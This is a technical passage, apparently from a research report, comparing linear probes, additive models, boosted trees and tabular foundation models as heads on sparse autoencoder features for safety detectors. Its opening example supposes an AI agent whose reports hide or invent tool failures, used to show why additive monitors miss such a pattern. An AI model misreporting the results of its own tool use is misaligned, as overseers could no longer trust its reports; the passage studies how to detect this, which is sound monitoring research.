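An additive model fails completely when one feature reverses the effect of another. An agent's deception could follow this pattern. Suppose one feature is on when a tool has failed, and another is on when the agent's report mentions a failure. The report is usually honest if both features are on or both are off, and usually deceptive if only one is on.

| | Report mentions no failure | Report mentions a failure |
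|---|---|---|
| Tool worked | 5% deceptive | 95% deceptive |
| Tool failed | 95% deceptive | 5% deceptive |

Mentioning a failure raises the log-odds of deception by 5.9 if the tool worked and lowers them by 5.9 if it failed. An additive model has to apply the same change in both cases. If the four combinations have equal numbers of rows, its best prediction is 50% for every row, and its AUC is 0.5. Fitting a curve to each column doesn't help, because both columns are on/off.

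A tree of depth two can represent the pattern with three splits, but XGBoost may not find them. Splitting on either column leaves half the rows on each side deceptive, so the first split has zero gain. With 1,000 rows, each of the two splits below it would have a gain of about 199. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* acknowledges that adding one split at a time fails in some edge cases. A reply to the XGBoost forum question *Is that possible to fit a xor problem with xgboost?* recommends designing the input features so that such data doesn't arise. One way is to add the product of two columns as a new column. A polynomial probe does this for many pairs at once.

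Real tables are rarely so balanced. If both columns are usually off and fire independently, each one alone predicts deception, because it usually fires without the other. The first split then has a positive gain, and later splits can find the interaction. A linear probe gives both columns positive weights, so it gives its highest deception scores to rows where both fire, even though those rows are honest reports of real failures. That error might matter more to a safety team than the modest loss of AUC suggests.

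### Adding a few pairs to an additive model

Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, propose a compromise between a GAM and a full tree ensemble. Their model, GA²M, adds a limited set $\mathcal S$ of pairs to the curves:

$$s = b + \sum_j g_j(z_j) + \sum_{(j,k)\in\mathcal S} g_{jk}(z_j,z_k)$$

A person can view each $g_{jk}$ as a heat map. The explainable boosting machine can include such pairs too.

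Lou and colleagues first fit the curves and hold them fixed. A method called FAST then searches for pairs of features that explain the remaining errors. For each pair, it places one cut on each feature, which divides the rows into four groups, and predicts the average remaining error in each group. It tries all combinations of cuts and ranks the pair by how much the best combination reduces the squared error. Boosting then fits a surface for each of the top pairs. Because FAST chooses the two cuts together, it can find a balanced sign reversal, which gives an ordinary tree no gain at its first split. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) selects its pairs in the same way.

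Lou and colleagues' results on five classification datasets show the value of curves separately from that of interactions. The figures are percentage error rates on a held-out fifth of the data.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | GAM | GA²M | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 6.22 | 5.09 | 4.78 | 4.76 |
| Gisette | 15.78 | 3.95 | 2.91 | 3.25 |
| Magic | 17.11 | 14.85 | 13.88 | 12.45 |
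| Letter | 27.54 | 17.84 | 8.62 | 6.16 |
| Physics | 30.02 | 28.83 | 28.20 | 28.48 |

Curves alone gave most of the improvement on four of the five datasets. The exception is Letter, a letter-recognition task on which interactions roughly halved the error. Spambase is the most similar to a table of SAE features, since most of its columns are word frequencies in emails. Adding pairwise interactions lowered its error by only 0.31 points, less than the standard deviation of either result. The large improvement on Gisette may have little to do with curves, because the logistic regression probably overfitted with about 5,000 columns and 4,800 training rows.

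### How to measure interactions

The simplest test is to fit boosted trees of depth one and deeper trees on the same examples and features, then compare them on held-out data. The team should tune the number of trees for each depth, because shallow trees usually need more rounds. It can also keep the depth the same and use XGBoost's interaction constraints, which list the groups of features that may appear together on a branch. With one feature per group, even deep trees form an additive model.

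Friedman and Popescu compared a linear model, an additive model and a model with interactions on simulated data with 5,000 rows and 100 columns, only eight of which affected the outcome. They built in one interaction among three features and another between two. As a fraction of the error from always predicting the median, the error was 0.69 for the linear model, 0.61 for the additive model and 0.49 for the model with interactions. Including the additive model made it possible to tell how much of the improvement came from curved effects of individual features. Dugan and colleagues compared logistic regression with XGBoost at depth six but did not include an additive model. If XGBoost had won by a wide margin, the reason could have been either curves or interactions.

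A deeper model can perform worse than a shallower one even when interactions exist. Friedman and Popescu point out that large trees can do worse when the effects are mostly simple, because they use up rules on complicated combinations. A tree can also split on several features along one path without any interaction between them. For example, a tree of depth two whose four leaves score 0, 1, 2 and 3 can be exactly the sum of one feature worth 1 and another worth 2.

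To find out which features interact, Friedman and Popescu use partial dependence. Let $F_{jk}(z_j,z_k)$ be the model's average output, here in log-odds, when features $j$ and $k$ take the given values and all other features keep the values they have in the data. $F_j$ and $F_k$ are the same averages for one feature at a time, and all three are shifted to have mean zero. The H-statistic is

$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_i\left[F_{jk}(z_{ij},z_{ik})-F_j(z_{ij})-F_k(z_{ik})\right]^2}{\sum_i F_{jk}(z_{ij},z_{ik})^2}$$

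It is the share of the pair's joint effect that the two separate effects don't explain. For the balanced sign reversal, it is 1.

For rare features, $H^2$ can be very small even when the interaction is large. In the malware example with a true rate of 95%, $H^2$ is about 0.05 if each feature fires in 10% of rows, and about 0.006 if each fires in 1%. The interaction is 2.7 in both cases, but it affects fewer rows in the second. A team that ranks pairs by $H^2$ could therefore overlook a dangerous combination that appears in only a few texts.

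The statistic can also give high values to the wrong pairs. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) reports a simulation in which it missed the true interaction and ranked two pairs of irrelevant features highest. A likely cause is that the denominator is tiny for features that hardly affect the output, so a little noise can produce a large value. Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variance of the whole model's output instead when only influential interactions matter.

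They also describe how correlated columns create false interactions. If two columns carry nearly the same information, a model can imitate a nonlinear effect of one by combining both, so SAE feature splitting is likely to cause this problem. To counter it, they favour repeated splits on a feature that the path already uses. To judge whether a value of $H$ is surprising, they fit an additive model, draw artificial labels from its predicted probabilities, and refit the full model to those labels. The artificial data contain no true interactions, so the resulting values of $H$ show what chance and correlation can produce.

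FAST also makes mistakes when columns are correlated, but later boosting can correct some of them. In a simulation by Lou and colleagues, FAST selected a false pair because one feature in that pair had a correlation of 0.95 with a feature in a true pair. The false pair's weight fell quickly as boosting continued.

### Too many pairs, too few rows

An SAE with 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs of features. If none of them interacted, about 6.7 million would still pass a test for interaction at the 5% level. Keeping only 128 features leaves 8,128 pairs, of which about 400 would pass by chance.

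Even 8,128 pairs are a lot for a typical safety dataset. Lou and colleagues tested FAST on simulated data with 100 features, which form 4,950 pairs, and 1,000 built-in interactions. FAST needed about a million rows to reach an average precision above 0.7, where 1 means every true pair ranks above every false one. It did poorly with fewer rows than pairs. This test was deliberately hard. On a function with ten inputs and 11 true pairs, FAST ranked ten of the 11 at the top using 10,000 rows.

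Sparse columns make the problem worse, because only rows in which both features fire can show how they interact. If each feature fires independently in 2% of rows, both fire in 0.04%, so a table of 1,000 rows probably contains no example. A table of 10,000 rows would contain four on average, which is the minimum XGBoost allows in a leaf by default when the predicted probability is 0.5. Related features fire together more often than this, but on a small table XGBoost may still fail to beat a linear probe simply because the data contains too few examples of the interactions.

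### Has the language model already computed the interactions?

Interactions among SAE features may also be few, because a language model is a deep nonlinear network and may already have combined simple concepts into more useful ones. If it represents "pathogen in aerosol form" as a single concept, the SAE can give that concept its own feature. A linear probe then needs only one weight for the concept, and a tree has no interaction left to learn for it.

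The SAE's encoder can also combine signals. Suppose a feature adds a pathogen signal to an aerosol signal, each either 0 or 1, subtracts 1.5, and applies ReLU. The feature is positive if both signals are present and zero otherwise. A pair of features can also detect when two on/off signals $A$ and $B$ differ, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(A-B) + \mathrm{ReLU}(B-A)$ is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. A linear head on SAE features can therefore detect patterns that a linear probe on the raw activations of the same token would miss.

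The RAGLens feature for unsupported numbers and dates seems to be such a combination. It fires, for example, on an age of 34 when no source document gives an age. Without it, a detector would have to combine a feature for numbers with some sign that the number is missing from the source. Xiong and colleagues had GPT-5 write the description from 24 examples, and case studies with altered inputs supported it. The GAM also beat XGBoost and a neural network on the features they selected, as expected if most useful combinations were already single features. However, selecting features one at a time may have removed some that only trees could use.

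The argument fails when the SAE has no column for the combination. SAEs are trained for reconstruction and sparsity, so a safety-relevant combination may not get its own feature. It may be in the part of the activations that the SAE doesn't reconstruct, or splitting and absorption may spread it over several columns. Trees could then rebuild the combination from simpler columns, given enough rows.

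Pooling limits how well they can do so. After maximum pooling, a text that mentions a pathogen in its first paragraph and an aerosol in its last has the same two active columns as a text about spraying the pathogen. The language model's feature for the combination could separate the two texts, but no head can tell them apart from the pooled pathogen and aerosol columns alone.

A team can test the argument by repeating the comparison between depth-one and deeper trees with larger SAEs. If larger SAEs contain more ready-made combinations, the advantage of deeper trees should shrink as SAE size increases. But larger SAEs also have more feature absorption, which could hide the effect.

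## What does research on tabular data predict?

Benchmarks on ordinary tables predict that boosted trees will beat logistic regression when a table has many rows and few columns. This prediction is less reliable for SAE tables, which are wider and sparser than almost any table in the benchmarks. The benchmarks also show that pretrained neural networks overtook boosted trees as the strongest models for ordinary tables in 2025 and 2026.

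### The case for trees

Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared random forests and boosted trees with four neural networks on 45 tabular datasets. They capped most training sets at 10,000 rows and tried about 400 hyperparameter settings per model on each dataset. The trees predicted better than the neural networks at every number of settings tried, from one to about 400.

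That study used linear models only to filter tables. It dropped any table on which a default logistic or linear regression scored within 5% of both a default neural network and a default boosted model. The results therefore describe tables on which a linear model is known to fall short, and a safety team can't assume its own table is one of them.

In *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?*, McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues (2023) included a linear model among the 19 algorithms they ranked. They used 176 classification tables and tried up to 30 settings per algorithm. The figures below are average ranks by accuracy on the 98 tables that nearly all the algorithms could handle, where 1 is best and 19 is worst. CatBoost and LightGBM are boosted trees, like XGBoost.

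| | All 98 tables | The 57 with at most 1,250 rows |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 5.50 | 5.37 |
| XGBoost | 6.87 | 8.30 |
| Random forest | 8.26 | 7.65 |
| LightGBM | 8.46 | 10.00 |
| Logistic regression | 12.18 | 10.21 |

Logistic regression did poorly overall, but on small tables it nearly matched LightGBM and closed most of the gap to XGBoost. CatBoost kept its lead over logistic regression, so having few rows doesn't rule out trees in general. Results also varied a lot between tables, with logistic regression coming first on at least one and last on at least one other.

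The team then looked for properties of a table that predict which models do well. Boosted trees did better relative to neural networks when tables had many rows per column, which the team attributes to having more rows behind each split. The trees also did better when columns varied widely in how skewed or heavy-tailed they were. SAE columns vary in this way, since some features fire in most texts and others in almost none, but SAE tables usually have few rows per column.

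### Where boosted trees rank now

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public leaderboard, still running, that began with 51 datasets selected from 1,053. In the first results, CatBoost ranked first when each model used its single best setting. When each model could average its predictions across several settings, the top three were TabM (a neural network), LightGBM, and RealMLP (also a neural network).

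On the smaller tables, the best model was TabPFN, a tabular foundation model. Such a model is a neural network that its makers train once, usually on artificial tables. To use it on a new table, a team gives it the labelled rows together with the unlabelled ones, and it predicts the missing labels without any further training. The Neuralk-AI Research Team (2026), in *Seldon TFM family*, describes the quantity that such a network learns to approximate:

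$$P(y \mid \mathbf{x}, D) = \int P(m \mid D)\, P(y \mid \mathbf{x}, m)\, dm$$

Here $D$ is the set of labelled rows, $\mathbf{x}$ is a new row, $y$ is its label, and $m$ is one possible process that could have generated the table. The formula averages the predictions of all such processes and gives more weight to those that fit the labelled rows. The artificial training tables determine the range of processes, so the model works well on a real table only if that table resembles the artificial ones.

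These models now lead TabArena by a wide margin. The table shows the September 2026 results that Jäger, Erickson and colleagues (2026) published in *TabPFN-3.5*. Elo ratings are based on pairwise comparisons. A 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 91%, and a default random forest is rated 1,000. The last column is the average share of a model's error that switching to the best model for each dataset would remove.

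| | Elo | Avoidable error |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1866 | 7.0% |
| TabFM (Google's foundation model) | 1780 | 6.1% |
| RealMLP, tuned and averaged | 1474 | 14.3% |
| LightGBM, tuned and averaged | 1404 | 16.4% |
| CatBoost, tuned and averaged | 1394 | 16.1% |
| XGBoost, tuned and averaged | 1352 | 17.1% |
| XGBoost, default settings | 1203 | 20.1% |

By these ratings, TabPFN-3.5 should beat a tuned XGBoost about 95% of the time, but often by a small margin. For example, removing 17% of XGBoost's error would raise an AUC of 0.950 to about 0.959. The top ten methods were all foundation models or automated systems that combine many models. The order at the top changes from month to month. *Mitra-v2* (Kong, 2026) ranked Amazon's new model first among single models on 10 November, and six days later the Neuralk-AI team's Seldon was fourth of 109 entries.

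Boosted trees are still fast once trained. A tuned CatBoost model took 0.04 seconds to score 1,000 rows, while TabPFN-3.5 took 0.44 seconds. Huang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions*, found the same trade-off between accuracy and speed when forecasting company earnings. TabFM was more accurate than every tree model, but several tree models were faster.

Some foundation models can also learn patterns like the balanced sign reversal, which ordinary boosting tends to miss. Eight-bit parity is a harder version, in which the label depends on whether the number of ones is odd or even. Three models solved the Neuralk-AI team's test of it, including both Seldon models tested.

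The main obstacle to using TabPFN on SAE tables is the number of columns. The first TabPFN took up to 1,000 rows and 100 columns, and TabPFN-3.5 takes up to a million rows and 6,000 columns. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports tests with up to 20,000 columns, but only with 1,000 rows. A small team's table from an SAE with 16,384 features would just fit within those limits.

A tabular foundation model can accept a wide table without using all of it. *Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks* (2026) explains that TabPFN-3, at its default settings, reads a wide table in at most 32 separate passes of up to 200 columns each. It therefore reads at most 6,400 columns, so it would ignore 61% of a table with 16,384 columns. Fewer than one in 200 pairs of columns would ever appear in the same pass, so the model would miss almost all interactions between features. A team trying one of these models should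 select columns first.

### Three reasons why trees did well

Grinsztajn and colleagues changed their tabular datasets in several ways to find out why trees had outperformed neural networks. Only part of their explanation applies to linear models.

The first reason is that ordinary tables contain many uninformative columns. When the team removed the half of the columns that a random forest rated least important, the accuracy of boosted trees hardly changed. Removing such columns narrowed the gap between trees and standard neural networks, and adding columns of random noise widened it. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *TabPFN*, also found that added noise columns hurt standard networks and the first TabPFN but had little effect on LightGBM. An SAE table has thousands of columns that are irrelevant to any one task, which probably favors trees over standard networks. This is a weaker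 reason to choose trees over logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which also ignores most useless columns.

The second reason is that the true relationship between the columns and the label is often irregular. Smoothing the training labels, so that rows with similar values got similar labels, made the trees much less accurate but barely affected the neural networks. This suggests that the networks hadn't been learning the sharp changes. A linear model can't learn them either, so this advantage of trees should carry over to SAE features if a feature's effect jumps or levels off as its activation grows.

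The third reason is that each column of an ordinary table is usually meaningful on its own. Age and weight are useful quantities to split on, while a mixture such as 0.6 × age − 0.8 × weight usually isn't. A tree tests one column at a time, so it benefits when individual columns are informative. To test this explanation, the team randomly rotated each table, which replaces every column with a mixture of all of them but loses no information. The ranking of the models reversed, with the neural networks beating the trees.

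### Why rotation matters for activations

A learning method is rotation-invariant if rotating both the training data and the test data leaves its predictions unchanged. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which penalises the sum of squared weights, has this property. Let $R$ be the rotation, so that each row $\mathbf{x}$ becomes $R\mathbf{x}$. If the model also rotates its weights, then

$$(R\mathbf{w})\cdot(R\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}, \qquad \|R\mathbf{w}\|^2 = \|\mathbf{w}\|^2$$

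Every score and the penalty stay the same, so the best model on the rotated data makes the same predictions as before. Trees don't have this property, and neither do linear models with an L1 penalty. A weight of 1 on a single column has an L1 penalty of 1, but if a rotation spreads that weight evenly over 2,500 columns, each gets a weight of 0.02 and the penalty rises to 50.

Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proved that any rotation-invariant method needs a number of training rows that grows, in the worst case, at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns. Grinsztajn and colleagues explain that such a method has to find the meaningful directions before it can discard the others. Ng also showed that logistic regression with an L1 penalty needs a number of rows that grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant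 columns. Going from 8,000 to 16,000 irrelevant columns doubles the number of rows needed under proportional growth, but raises it by only about 8% under logarithmic growth.

Raw activations are like a rotated table, because a concept is usually a direction that involves many entries. Suppose a concept is spread evenly over 2,500 entries, each with independent noise of the same size. A linear probe can add up all the entries, but a tree splits on one entry at a time, where the signal is 50 times weaker relative to the noise than in the sum. The tree would need a very large number of splits to approximate the sum. The choice of axes doesn't affect an L2 probe, which is one reason it suits raw activations.

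An SAE is meant to supply better axes. If it has a feature for the concept, a tree needs only one split. The rotation argument therefore predicts that trees will gain much more than linear probes from a switch to SAE features. It doesn't predict that trees will overtake linear probes, because a linear probe also needs only one weight for that feature. It also suggests that a linear probe on SAE features should use an L1 penalty or a selected subset of features, since an L2 penalty on the full set could require many more training examples.

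Splitting and absorption weaken this prediction because both spread a concept over several columns. Trees then have to recombine those columns, although there are far fewer of them than entries in a raw activation.

### Are SAE tables within the benchmarks' range?

The table below compares the benchmarks' limits with the SAE tables of Kantamneni and colleagues. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) presents BeyondArena, an extension of TabArena.

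| | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| Grinsztajn and colleagues | At least about 3,000 | Fewer than one per ten rows; at most 54 for classification |
| McElfresh and colleagues | 32 to about 1 million | Up to 4,297 among the 36 hardest tables |
| TabArena | 500 to 250,000 for training | At most two of 38 classification tables have more than 500 |
| BeyondArena | 100 to 1 million for training | More than 100 counts as high-dimensional |
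| Kantamneni and colleagues | Up to 1,024 for training | About 16,000 to 1 million; 16 or 128 after selection |

No full SAE table in that last row falls within the limits of the 2022 benchmark. A table with 16,384 columns would need more than 163,840 rows. Even the 610,000 documents of Dugan and colleagues fall slightly short, because their 65,536 columns would require more than 655,360. Selecting 16 or 128 columns makes a table narrow enough, but 1,024 rows are still too few.

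The selection rules also left out other traits of SAE tables. Grinsztajn and colleagues removed numerical columns with between three and nine distinct values, which would exclude any SAE feature that fires in only two to eight texts with a different strength each time. They also balanced the two classes, whereas confirmed cases of deception are rare. *GRANDE* (2023) criticises their benchmark for removing class imbalance and high dimensionality, which it describes as among the main difficulties of real tables. Erickson and colleagues excluded tables made from images or other non-tabular data unless tabular models were clearly a reasonable choice, so a table that a language model computed from text might not have qualified.

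The few wide tables in these benchmarks show that trees can do well even when there are many columns. In the study by McElfresh and colleagues, XGBoost came first and a random forest second on guillermo, which has 20,000 rows and 4,297 columns. Boosted trees took the top three places on Bioresponse, which has 3,751 rows and 1,777 columns. However, both tables come from the study's list of hard datasets, and the rules for that list favoured tables on which simple models did badly.

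Purucker and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a table's width from that of its size. Foundation models trailed tuned trees and neural networks on tables with more than 100 columns. However, 35% of those tables also had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 4% of the narrower ones. After the team controlled for size and other properties, width had no significant effect. TabPFN-3.5 has since taken first place on BeyondArena overall.

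Some tables in biology are closer to the width of an SAE. *TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026) compared 23 models on 94 biomedical tables, many from genetics and related fields. Foundation models did best as a family, but trees and tuned neural networks were competitive and often performed best when time was limited. *RamanBench* (2026) tested foundation models on spectra with more columns than the models' developers recommend and found no systematic loss of accuracy. However, neighbouring points of a spectrum carry similar information, so a model can skip many of them, whereas skipping a rare SAE feature could mean missing the only sign of a dangerous topic.

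### What word counts suggest

Text classification with word counts is a closer match. In the bag-of-words method, each row is a document, each column is a word, and each entry is the number of times the word occurs in the document. A common variant, TF-IDF, gives less weight to words that appear in many documents. These tables are as wide and sparse as SAE tables. For instance, the news collection used in *Random Intersection Trees* (2013) has 47,148 columns, one per word stem.

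Linear models have been the standard choice for sparse data like this for decades, and *Linear Classifier* (2023) still recommends them as a baseline alongside modern language models. Part of the reason was memory use. *Exploiting random projections and sparsity with random forests and gradient boosting methods* (2017) points out that standard tree software stored all the zeros and so needed far more memory. XGBoost avoids this problem by skipping the zeros.

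The statistical reason still applies. Suppose 400 words each appear in 10% of texts, independently, and each raises or lowers the log-odds of the label by 0.3. Together they are informative, because the sum of their effects has a standard deviation of 1.8. But with 1,000 training texts, half of them positive, only about 100 contain any given word. The word shifts the share of positives among those texts by about 5 percentage points, which is also about the standard error of that share. A tree that looks for the best single split will therefore choose words largely by luck. A linear model can give all 400 words a small weight, and many of the errors in those weights cancel out when it adds up the words' contributions.

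Measured results are closer than the tradition suggests. One of the hard tables used by McElfresh and colleagues, cnae-9, contains word counts from the business descriptions of Brazilian companies, in 1,080 rows and 857 columns. The three best models on it were all neural networks. The best boosted model was 0.10 behind the winner in normalised log loss and the best simple baseline was 0.11 behind, so those two practically tied. However, the simple baselines include random forests and nearest neighbours as well as linear models.

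Nonlinear models do better with fewer columns and more rows, as Lou and colleagues found on Spambase, which has 57 columns and about 4,600 emails.

Tree models sometimes beat linear models on wide text tables too. In *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* (2026), a random forest on TF-IDF columns classified sentences into five stylistic classes with 95.3% accuracy, beating both logistic regression and a linear support vector machine. The paper attributes this partly to one class whose sentences were too scattered for a linear boundary to separate. *Predicting In-game Actions from Interviews of NBA Players* (2019) also found that random forests beat linear models on word counts from interviews.

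SAE features should suit a linear model better than word counts do, because the language model's activations already reflect context. For example, "culture" can refer to bacteria or to opera. A word-count model needs the counts of other words to distinguish the two meanings, but an SAE can have a separate feature for each.

### Predictions for SAE features

The benchmarks and the word-count results lead to five predictions, some better supported than others.

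- **Many rows, few columns:** With around 10,000 texts or more and at most a few hundred selected features, boosted trees should beat logistic regression if the effects of the features jump, level off or depend on each other. Ordinary tables support this well.
- **Few rows, many weak features:** With about 1,000 texts and thousands of columns that each add a little evidence, a linear model with a suitable penalty should match or beat boosted trees. The support is weaker here, because the averages for small tables still favour CatBoost and the word-count results are mixed.
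- **One dominant feature:** If a single feature nearly determines the label and only its presence matters, the two heads should tie.
- **Raw activations:** Trees should do worse than a linear probe on raw activations, and SAE features should reduce or close that gap. This follows from the rotation argument, as long as the SAE has features for the relevant concepts.
- **Foundation models:** On a few hundred selected features, a model such as TabPFN-3.5 should usually beat boosted trees. If it doesn't beat logistic regression either, the selected features probably contain little nonlinear signal for any head to find.

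## Do trees beat linear classifiers on the same sparse features?

In the largest comparison so far, which dealt with machine-written text, boosted trees beat logistic regression on SAE features when the test texts came from the same source as the training texts. Most of that advantage disappeared on texts from other sources. In a second comparison, on unsupported answers, a GAM beat both. In a third, on personal data, a random forest did best and went into production. Bricken and colleagues, by contrast, used single decision trees on bioweapons prompts.

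### Machine-written text

Dugan and colleagues trained both heads on about 610,000 English texts from COLING, a collection of writing by humans and 41 language models. They tested the heads on another 261,000 COLING texts and on three shifted sets. Two of these, devtest and test, are later parts of COLING, and the third is a separate benchmark, RAID. The shifts are moderate because material such as arXiv papers and Wikipedia articles appears in both the training and test data.

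The features come from SAEs on the language model Gemma 2 2B, in three versions. The first uses publicly available SAEs unchanged. For the second, the team trained those SAEs further on COLING texts. For the third, they fine-tuned Gemma to detect machine-written text and then trained the SAEs on its new activations. They also repeated each comparison after masking every feature whose automatic description did not predict its activations well, which removed about half the features of the unmodified SAEs.

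Each cell below gives the true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate, in percent, first for logistic regression and then for XGBoost.

| Features | Same source | COLING devtest | COLING test | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified SAEs | 84.0 → 92.8 | 90.4 → 87.8 | 81.8 → 79.1 | 86.4 → 87.8 |
| Fine-tuned SAEs | 86.8 → 95.6 | 91.2 → 91.4 | 89.1 → 88.6 | 85.5 → 89.6 |
| Fine-tuned model and SAEs | 98.1 → 98.5 | 63.5 → 71.8 | 47.8 → 46.3 | 61.5 → 71.3 |
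| Unmodified SAEs, masked | 75.5 → 82.7 | 80.5 → 79.8 | 61.3 → 69.7 | 78.6 → 76.5 |
| Fine-tuned SAEs, masked | 81.4 → 89.1 | 92.3 → 92.6 | 89.2 → 86.2 | 84.4 → 86.0 |
| Fine-tuned model and SAEs, masked | 96.7 → 90.9 | 67.9 → 74.1 | 49.1 → 50.9 | 64.5 → 54.8 |

On texts from the training source, XGBoost won five of the six comparisons, four of them by 7 to 9 points. With the unmodified SAEs, it missed 7.2% of the machine-written texts, less than half the 16.0% that logistic regression missed.

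On the shifted sets, XGBoost won 10 of 18 comparisons, and its average gain fell from 4.5 points to 1.1. By AUC it won only 8 of the 18, and the average difference was almost zero. The individual results vary a lot. On RAID, with features from the fine-tuned model, XGBoost gained 9.8 points without the mask and lost 9.7 with it. The team reports one score per setting, so it isn't clear how much these figures would change if they refitted the heads.

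The fine-tuned model is also the only case in which XGBoost did worse than logistic regression on familiar texts, by 5.8 points after masking. Fine-tuning may explain this, because it trains Gemma to make the answer readable by a simple classification layer at the end of the network, so the features probably already suit a linear classifier. Without the mask, logistic regression detected 98.1% of the machine-written texts, which left trees little room to improve.

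On the shifted sets, logistic regression on the fine-tuned Gemma's SAE features had more room to improve. The model's own classification layer did much better, catching 77.9% on devtest and 74.9% on RAID. XGBoost on the same features closed 58% of the gap on devtest and 73% on RAID, though it fell further behind on the COLING test set. Dugan and colleagues take this as a sign that interactions between features matter at a strict threshold, but nonlinear effects of single features could have produced the same gains.

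### Are the features mostly additive?

Overall, they conclude that the SAE features are "primarily additive with minimal interaction terms". Their main evidence is a comparison with gram2vec, a set of more than 930 hand-made linguistic features such as rates of punctuation marks, parts of speech and function words. XGBoost improved on logistic regression much more with gram2vec than with the SAE features. But logistic regression also left much more room for improvement with gram2vec, as these results on texts from the training source show.

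| | Hand-made features | Unmodified SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, logistic regression | 81.9 | 97.1 |
| AUC, XGBoost | 93.1 | 98.9 |
| Share of the shortfall from 100 removed | 62% | 62% |
| Missed at 5% false positives, logistic regression | 63.8% | 16.0% |
| Missed at 5% false positives, XGBoost | 30.8% | 7.2% |
| Share of misses removed | 52% | 55% |

On familiar texts, XGBoost removed about the same share of the errors with both feature sets, so the SAE features' smaller gain in points is weak evidence that they are more additive. The contrast is clearer on the shifted sets, where XGBoost raised AUC by 1.9, 3.8 and 6.0 points with the hand-made features but changed it by −0.5, −1.3 and +1.1 points with the unmodified SAE features.

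Even the large gain on hand-made features may not come from interactions between features. Suppose language models use commas at a steady, moderate rate, while some people use many and others hardly any. A very low or very high rate would then suggest a human author. A linear classifier can't capture this pattern with a single weight on comma rate, but a model that fits a curve to that feature can. Rates like this are nonzero in almost every text, so they give a curve more variation to fit than a column that is usually zero.

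The linear head's L1 penalty also complicates the comparison. Dugan and colleagues wanted reviewers to be able to read the features behind each verdict, so they set the penalty to leave between 30 and 100 contributing features in a typical text. Within that range, they chose the setting that scored best on the same-source test set, but a weaker penalty might have scored higher. About 100 features contributed to a typical text with the first two versions of the SAEs, and about 54 with the third.

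An L1 penalty tends to exclude rare features first. The team divided each feature by its root mean square, the square root of its average squared value. A feature that fires with a fixed strength in a share $f$ of the texts therefore has the value $1/\sqrt f$ whenever it fires. Suppose that half the texts are machine-written, every prediction starts at 0.5, and the feature fires only in machine-written texts. The average push that the data give its weight is then

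$$f \cdot 0.5 \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt f} = 0.5\sqrt f$$

This is 0.25 for a feature that fires in a quarter of texts, but only 0.005 for one that fires in one text in 10,000. The penalty pushes every weight toward zero equally, so it can reduce the rare feature's weight to zero while keeping the common feature, even though both are perfectly reliable.

XGBoost had no such limit. Its 150 trees, each up to six tests deep, could make up to 9,450 splits. The team trained it to minimise squared error, which gives each text a second derivative of 1, so XGBoost's default minimum child weight of 1 allows a leaf to hold a single text. Some of its gain may therefore come from using more features, including rare ones, rather than from fitting curves or interactions. Training a linear head with a weaker penalty could test this, though its verdicts would take longer to read.

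Squared error also put XGBoost at a disadvantage, because the trees then add up probabilities instead of log-odds. In the earlier malware example, logistic regression reaches the 55% harm rate when both features are present, without an interaction term. Adding up probabilities gives only 19% (the 1% base rate plus 9 points for each feature), so a tree has to use both features on one path to match the linear model. The team also doesn't report tuning XGBoost's settings.

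So both heads may have performed below their best, and the size of the true gap is uncertain. In this experiment, a linear head with 100 or fewer contributing features per text did about as well as an untuned XGBoost on shifted texts. The experiment doesn't show how much of XGBoost's advantage on familiar texts came from interactions between features.

### Unsupported answers

Xiong and colleagues come closer to separating the effect of curves from that of interactions, because they compared four heads on the same selected features: logistic regression, a GAM, a small neural network and XGBoost. Their detector, RAGLens, uses the GAM. On answers written by the language model Llama2-7B, it reached an AUC of 0.84 on RAGTruth and 0.88 on Dolly, another collection of answers based on source documents. ReDeEP, the best earlier detector by that measure, reached 0.75 and 0.79. These results show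 that the whole pipeline works well, but not how much the head contributes.

In the comparison of heads, the GAM consistently beat logistic regression across several language models and datasets, and it also beat the neural network and XGBoost. The team shows those results only in a chart, but gives exact AUCs for logistic regression and the GAM on RAGTruth, all with maximum pooling.

| RAGTruth task | Logistic regression, all features | Logistic regression, 1,000 selected | GAM, same 1,000 |
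|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.7305 | 0.7663 | 0.8191 |
| Question answering | 0.8344 | 0.8472 | 0.8835 |
| Descriptions of structured data | 0.8397 | 0.8014 | 0.8454 |

The GAM's AUC was 0.036 to 0.053 higher than that of a linear head on the same 1,000 features. On structured data, however, a linear head on all the features came within 0.006 of the GAM. The clear gains from the GAM's curves are therefore on summaries and question answering.

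Some of those gains may come from better protection against overfitting. Cutting the features to 1,000 helped logistic regression on both tasks, which suggests that it had been fitting noise in the full table, and it may still have been doing so with 1,000 columns. The GAM had several safeguards: a limit of 32 bins per curve, a validation set made from 10% of the training data, and averaging over several fits. Comparing the GAM with a linear head whose penalty had been carefully tuned would show how much of the difference comes from the curves.

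The GAM is itself a boosted model, because Xiong and colleagues fitted it with the explainable boosting machine, using up to 1,000 rounds. The best head in this study was therefore a boosted model without interactions. It beat the boosted model with interactions, so the result is not evidence against boosted trees.

XGBoost can represent any sum of step curves if it has enough trees, so its loss to the GAM can't be due to a lack of flexibility. It more likely learned interactions that did not hold on new answers. RAGTruth contains nearly 18,000 answers, or about 6,000 per task on average, including the test data. Dugan and colleagues had roughly 100 times as many training texts, which gave them many more examples of features firing together. XGBoost may also have had poor settings, since Xiong and colleagues describe how they configured the GAM but not the other heads.

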